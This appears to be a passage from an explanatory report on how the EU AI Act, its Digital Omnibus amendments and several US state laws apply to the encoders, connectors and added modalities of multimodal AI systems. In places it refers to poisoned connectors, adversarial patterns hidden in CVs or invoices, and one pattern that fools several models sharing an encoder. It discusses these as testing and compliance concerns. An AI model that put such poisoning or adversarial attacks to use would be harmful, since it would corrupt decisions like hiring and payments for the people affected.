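Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. The European Union and several US states impose legal duties, but mainly on providers of whole models or finished systems, and rarely on makers of encoders or connectors. Adding a new kind of output creates a new duty more often than adding a new kind of input, which usually means updating documents.

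The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained network, and a system, which is the product built around it. The provider is the company that develops either one and offers it under its own name. The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

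The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), so guides to the Act written before that summer have the wrong dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It leaves the duties of general-purpose model providers in place.

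The office assistant is not high-risk, because reading invoices is not on the Annex III list. It would be high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants from scanned CVs and recorded interviews. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer who uses a general assistant this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties.

### Article 15 and the parts of a high-risk system

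Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system's provider must meet this requirement, whoever made the parts. The requirement also covers the parts indirectly. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned "pre-trained components used in training" and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An altered photograph of a CV clearly belongs in the last group.

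Article 15 covers a poisoned connector less clearly. In the attack that Wang and colleagues studied, the victim installs a finished connector and trains nothing, so a lawyer could argue that nobody used the component "in training". That argument probably wouldn't help the provider much, because Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its outputs. A recital (an explanatory note to the Act) reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes attacks on training data, trained models and other vulnerabilities of the system, which is broad enough to include a faulty image decoder.

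Article 15 gives no perturbation budget and no list of parts to test. Article 9 requires testing before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but the provider chooses them. A provider could choose only the error rate on clean CVs, and an authority would then have to show that this was not appropriate for the system's purpose. Technical standards should eventually narrow the choice. The legislators cite the delay in these standards as one reason for postponing the duties.

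The Act also uses "robustness" more narrowly than researchers do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning research applies the word to unwanted changes in output, whether the cause is adversarial or accidental. Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness in one paragraph and attacks under cybersecurity in the next. So under the Act, a CV that the server loads sideways is a robustness problem, while a CV with a hidden adversarial pattern is a cybersecurity problem.

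A system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus repeats this provision. The provider still has to show accuracy and robustness separately. The Cyber Resilience Act also comes closer than the AI Act to imposing a duty for individual components, because it requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including open-source ones. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027 and can cover software that is not high-risk AI.

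Outside assessors will rarely check any of this for a hiring tool, because the Act lets most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems. When the law involves an outside assessor, the Omnibus classifies the assessor's competence by technology. Conventional machine learning has separate codes for audio, for text, and for images and video, but all generative AI shares one code. An assessor approved for generative systems therefore needs no separate approval for images or speech, although attacks on the two differ.

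### Public encoders and connectors

A provider can't test a part properly without information from its supplier. Article 25(4) therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier may supply; the older text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* doesn't include it. The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching this paragraph, which in this part of the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

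The paragraph exempts suppliers who publish a tool, service, process or component under a free and open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose AI model. Before applying the exemption to an encoder, a lawyer has to decide whether the encoder is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's two indicators are that training took more than 10²³ operations and that the model can generate language, or pictures or video from text. CLIP generates none of these, and a connector does nothing useful without the parts around it. Whisper does produce text, but PYMNTS reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude models trained only for a narrow task such as transcribing speech.

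Public encoders and connectors are probably exempt. The exemption excludes general-purpose models from the exempt components, which would be pointless unless components could include models. The European Commission's *Recital 89* also supports this wider reading, since it refers to "AI components other than general-purpose AI models". A stricter reading is possible because the amended paragraph lists "AI model" separately from "components" when it creates the duty, but omits "AI model" from the exemption. On that reading, a public encoder would be an AI model and would not be exempt.

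For the applicant-screening version of the assistant, the likely results are:

| Part | Must the supplier and provider sign an agreement? |
|---|---|
| Speech encoder sold under a commercial licence | Yes |
| CLIP or Whisper, under an open-source licence | Probably not |
| Connector from a public site, under an open-source licence | Probably not |
| Connector from a public site, for research use only | Yes on paper, because the licence restricts use |
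| Open-weight language model that counts as general-purpose | Yes |
| Open-source image and video decoders | No |

The exemption relieves only the supplier. If an anonymous publisher uploads a poisoned connector under an open licence, the publisher does not have to give the provider any documents under Article 25, but the provider still has to meet Article 15. Recital 89 only encourages open-source developers to supply model cards and data sheets.

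Under a different paragraph, if a customer turns someone else's assistant into a high-risk system, the original provider must cooperate with the customer, who becomes the new provider. The Omnibus now specifies that this includes telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving technical access for testing. If tests had shown that the image encoder fails on altered documents, the original provider would have to disclose this where relevant. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably say so in their terms.

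### General-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, up to date and to give information to companies that build on the model. *Annex XII* requires this information to cover at least the model's architecture, number of parameters, kinds and formats of inputs and outputs, and the data used for training and testing. A provider that adds speech input must therefore update this information, but Annex XII does not require separate test results for the speech encoder.

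Providers of freely licensed open models don't have to produce either document if they publish the weights and information about architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group.

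activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the further duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They attach to the whole model, and only to large-scale dangers. A provider that tests spoken requests for help with a biological weapon is doing what the article asks, and one that never tests whether a faint pattern changes an invoice total may not be breaking it.

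Many providers follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks throughout a model's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code is more specific than the Act about kinds of input. Its documentation form lists input and output modalities separately, and signatories commit to running evaluations in the modalities relevant to a systemic risk. They must also update their safety report when a change materially weakens their reasons for accepting a risk, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. A signatory that adds speech might therefore have to evaluate spoken persuasion, but the code doesn't require it to test attacks on the speech encoder separately.

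A new modality can also help bring a model under Article 55. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it must consider the model's input and output modalities, among other criteria (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex XIII*). No other rule for general-purpose models comes closer to treating a new kind of input as a possible reason for new duties.

### A compute example: adding vision to a text model

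Developers often add vision to a language model that another company trained. The Act might then treat them as the provider of a new general-purpose model. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the dividing line is one third of the original training compute. The annex of the guidelines, in the text from the European Commission (2025), allows developers to estimate compute from the hardware they used or from the model's architecture. A common estimate of the second kind is

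compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how the weights should change. Take a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and add vision with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe:

- Original training: 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²² operations
- Adding vision: 6 × 7 billion × 1.3 billion ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

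The second figure assumes one pass through about 1.3 million examples of 1,000 tokens each, with every language-model weight trained. The last assumption overstates the compute for the first stage, where the language model is frozen, and correcting it gives about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Running the image encoder adds less than 1%. Without this correction, adding vision takes about 0.065% of the original compute. One third of the original compute would be 2.8 × 10²² operations, so the developer could repeat the whole process about 500 times before reaching it.

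This model only illustrates the ratio, because its original training took less than 10²³ operations and so, by the Commission's indicator, it was not a general-purpose model. A newer model of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, which is above that threshold. Adding vision to it in the same way would take less than 0.01% of the operations used in its original training.

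The answer could change if the developer also had to count the encoder's original training. CLIP's original training probably took about 10²² operations, roughly 12% of the first base model's compute. That is about 200 times the compute used for the vision training, but still below one third. If the base model's training compute is unknown, the developer can compare the modification with one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*.

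Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the one-third compute threshold is an indicative criterion for whether a change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Adding vision gives a model a new capability, so someone could argue that it makes the developer a provider, however little compute it uses. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. A developer who relies on the FAQ is unlikely to get into trouble, but compute is a poor measure of how vision training affects a model's refusals or its exposure to attack.

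If a developer did exceed the threshold, its duties would usually cover only the modification. But for a model with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* states that the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that anything the original provider develops from the same large training run remains the same model, even after release, and that the compute threshold applies only to other companies. An original provider that adds vision keeps its existing duties and must update its documents. If a customer adds vision, the original provider's documents no longer describe the result, and the customer usually has no duty to write new ones unless the finished system falls under another rule.

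### When a new modality does trigger an EU duty

| Change | Legal effect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original provider adds image input to a general-purpose model | Updated documentation, unless the open-source exemption applies | Since August 2025 |
| Another company adds image input below the compute threshold | Normally no new duties as a model provider | Since August 2025 |
| Provider adds image input to a hiring system that was on sale before the high-risk rules apply | All high-risk duties, if the design has changed significantly | From 2 December 2027 |
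| Provider adds spoken or picture output | Machine-readable marking of that output as AI-generated | Since August 2026; older systems by 2 December 2026 |
| Provider adds an image generator that can foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images | Ban, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards are in place | From 2 December 2026 |

The third row could matter most for multimodal stacks. Existing high-risk systems can stay on sale under the old rules as long as their design doesn't change. A new image encoder and a retrained language model look like a significant change, though the Act doesn't list them. The rule also gives providers a reason to add image and speech capabilities before December 2027, perhaps with less testing than they would do later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

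The last two rows concern outputs. Legislators based the new ban on what a system can produce in pictures, video, audio or similar material, and they look at safeguards around the whole system, such as filters and refusal training. No equivalent rule requires specific safeguards when a system starts accepting pictures.

### The United States

US federal guidance covers components more fully than the EU Act does, but it is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations map risks for all components of a system, including third-party software and data. Its profile for generative AI lists "value chain and component integration" as a separate risk. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and discusses poisoned third-party models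 and multimodal models. A tester can use the taxonomy to describe what an attacker knows about each component, but it sets no pass mark.

State laws are binding but mostly address whole models and their developers:

| Law | Who or what it covers | Components | Modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No separate duty for encoders or connectors | Transparency report lists output modalities |
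| California AB 2013, since January 2026 | Generative AI offered to the public | Training datasets, but not parts of the model | No special rule for a new input |
| California SB 942, since August 2026 | Generative AI with over a million monthly users | No separate duty for parts | Marking of images, video and audio |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | No separate duty for encoders or connectors | No separate duty to test each input |

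SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified frontier model. The report must list the model's output modalities but not its input modalities. If a developer added image input to a model that returns only text, the modalities entry would stay the same, even though strangers could now reach the model through images.

Where the EU uses a compute threshold, AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about training data when an update, including fine-tuning, materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. Adding vision to a public assistant would almost certainly qualify, whatever fraction of the original compute it took. The law requires a summary of the datasets but no test results, and it may not cover a tool that a company builds only for its own staff.

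Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An audit that checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan would cover an encoder only if the plan covered it. Before relying on such an audit, buyers should ask whether the auditors had the encoder and connector weights and tested them directly.

### Whether the law should set duties for parts

The strongest reason for such duties is traceability. *Open Source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, criticises the AI Act's definition of open source because it doesn't guarantee access to the training data or a practical way to reproduce the model. The article does not call for encoder tests, but its criticism also applies to encoders such as CLIP, whose training data outsiders can't check for poisoning. A bill of materials would at least record where an encoder came from.

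A second reason is that products share weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that one pattern could mislead several models with the same encoder. If ten companies build on that encoder, they could all learn about its weaknesses from one published test. Ten separate end-to-end tests would repeat much of the work, and each might use weak attacks. Foo and Lee's advice on auditing speech models also supports testing individual components.

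However, a duty on every component could fall on people who can't meet it. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's exemptions as recognition of open source's value for research and growth, but warns developers that they are "not blank cheques". A student who publishes a connector for free can't foresee whether someone will use it to caption holiday photographs or rank job applicants. If required to test for both uses, the student might stop publishing, which would leave companies with fewer parts that outsiders can examine. The Commission says it limits modifiers' duties to support innovation.

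Developers such as Google argue instead for system-level safeguards. Applied to the law, their argument implies that a certificate for a single part could give false assurance. An encoder that passes tests on street scenes may fail on receipts, and a connector that passes with one language model may fail with another. Suppliers might also test only against the weakest attack the rules allow.

These objections count against requiring every supplier to prove that its part is safe. They are much weaker against requiring the company that assembles and sells the stack to identify its parts, test them in their intended use and disclose what it knows about their failures. That company chooses the parts, knows how they will be used and earns the revenue. The EU will require much of this from providers of high-risk systems starting in December 2027. For an ordinary office assistant that can pay invoices,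 neither the AI Act nor the state laws above require these steps, so a buyer has to ask for them in the contract.
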